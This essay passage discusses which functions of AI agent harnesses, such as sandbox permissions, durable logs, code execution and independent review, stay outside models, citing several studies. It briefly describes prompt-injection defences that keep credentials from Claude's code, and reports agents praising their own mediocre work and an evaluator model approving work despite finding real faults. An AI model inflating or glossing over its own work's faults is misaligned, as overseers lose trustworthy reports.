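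The form of the training data also affects whether a model learns to work without its harness. *SkillCore* (2026) trained models on successful work after deleting the outside instructions that had guided it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way tried to call on such instructions in 2.6% of cases, down from 16.7%, and a judge preferred its work to the original model's 82.8% of the time. When the instructions stayed in the training data, the model called on them in 44.5% of cases, so training on a harness's records can make a model more dependent on the harness.

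Gai and colleagues used only imitation, whereas developers used reinforcement learning to teach their models to reason and summarise. Gai and colleagues' results are good evidence that a small network cannot compress a long search into a short output, but weak evidence that any particular function will stay outside frontier models, which are much larger and can write much longer traces.

### Functions that stay outside

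Some functions, most clearly permissions, remain in the harness for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox that by default limits where it can write files and blocks network access. Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens out of reach of the code Claude writes, so that a malicious instruction hidden in a web page cannot get Claude to reveal them. Anthropic notes that only limiting what a token allows would rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with it. This protection becomes more important as models become more capable.

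Durable storage is also hard to replace, because a model could learn to write better notes but something still has to store them. Anthropic's event log, for example, survives if the harness or the machine running it fails, and a new harness can resume from the last entry. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), stored records improved performance more than rules did. Removing a ledger and the controls that relied on it lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's score on new tasks by 0.145, while the full harness raised the score by only 0.092 over no harness. Removing a checkpoint or a set of hard prohibitions made no detectable difference in development tests.

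Models can now carry out long procedures in writing, but exact execution still happens outside the model, mainly because an interpreter does the same work faster, with less compute and almost no errors. Models learn through training to write the program and to recognise when to use it.

Independent checking is a mixed case. Models have become better at reviewing their own work, as Huang and Yang's olympiad results demonstrated. But Anthropic's engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the builder self-critical. The evaluator was also Claude, and in early runs it found real faults but then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. A better model could take over much of this checking, but its review of its own work would not be independent. Independence matters most when a model is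 consistently wrong about something or has a reason to hide a mistake.

Harnesses still have large effects on strong models in command-line tasks and the ARC-AGI-3 games. These effects are a different kind of evidence because they concern performance. Some come from faults in a harness and don't involve a function that a model would need to learn. Others come from functions that a future model could learn, such as deciding what to write down for later.

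### Two readings of the same history

A sceptic in 2021 might have said that language models could not solve problems that take many steps. Later models solved such problems, and people disagree about what that proves.

On one reading, the sceptic was right about the networks of 2021, but the limit was temporary. The later models are still transformers, and training gave them abilities the earlier ones lacked. Coding supports this reading, since scores rose while the harness became simpler, and the improvement must therefore have come mostly from the weights. GPT-4 Turbo scored 18% in a much more elaborate harness, which also suggests that better software alone would not have been enough.

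On the other reading, the sceptic was right that something had to be added. A larger network trained only to predict text would not have been enough. It also needed written reasoning and a new kind of training to make good use of it. These are still additions, even though the company now sells the combination as "the model". The poor scores of base models on ARC-AGI-1 and the theorems about a single pass support this reading. Corrêa and colleagues' planning test also supports it, since GPT-5 solved about ten times as many problems as GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length.

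The readings make different predictions, which researchers could test one function at a time:

| Experiment | If the old weights were the limit | If something had to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off written reasoning or notes in a new model | It keeps most of its advantage over the old model | It falls back towards the old model's score |
| Give an old model the new model's harness and as much room to write | It still fails | It recovers much of the difference |
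| Retrain a network of the old size, with no more room to write | It learns the function | It stays below the model with the addition |

Gai and colleagues' study is a small version of the third experiment, and its results favour the second reading for long searches. The second experiment needs care, because an old model may have room to write without having learned to use it. If the model fails when given that room but succeeds after reinforcement learning, both readings are partly right, because it needed both the trace and the training.

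Developers are best placed to run all three, since they have the weights of models that outsiders can use only through an interface, if at all. Results so far suggest that the answer depends on the function. Trouble editing files through an ordinary command line looks like a temporary limit of older weights. Following a long chain of dependent steps still requires somewhere to write them down, though the model now does this without being told.
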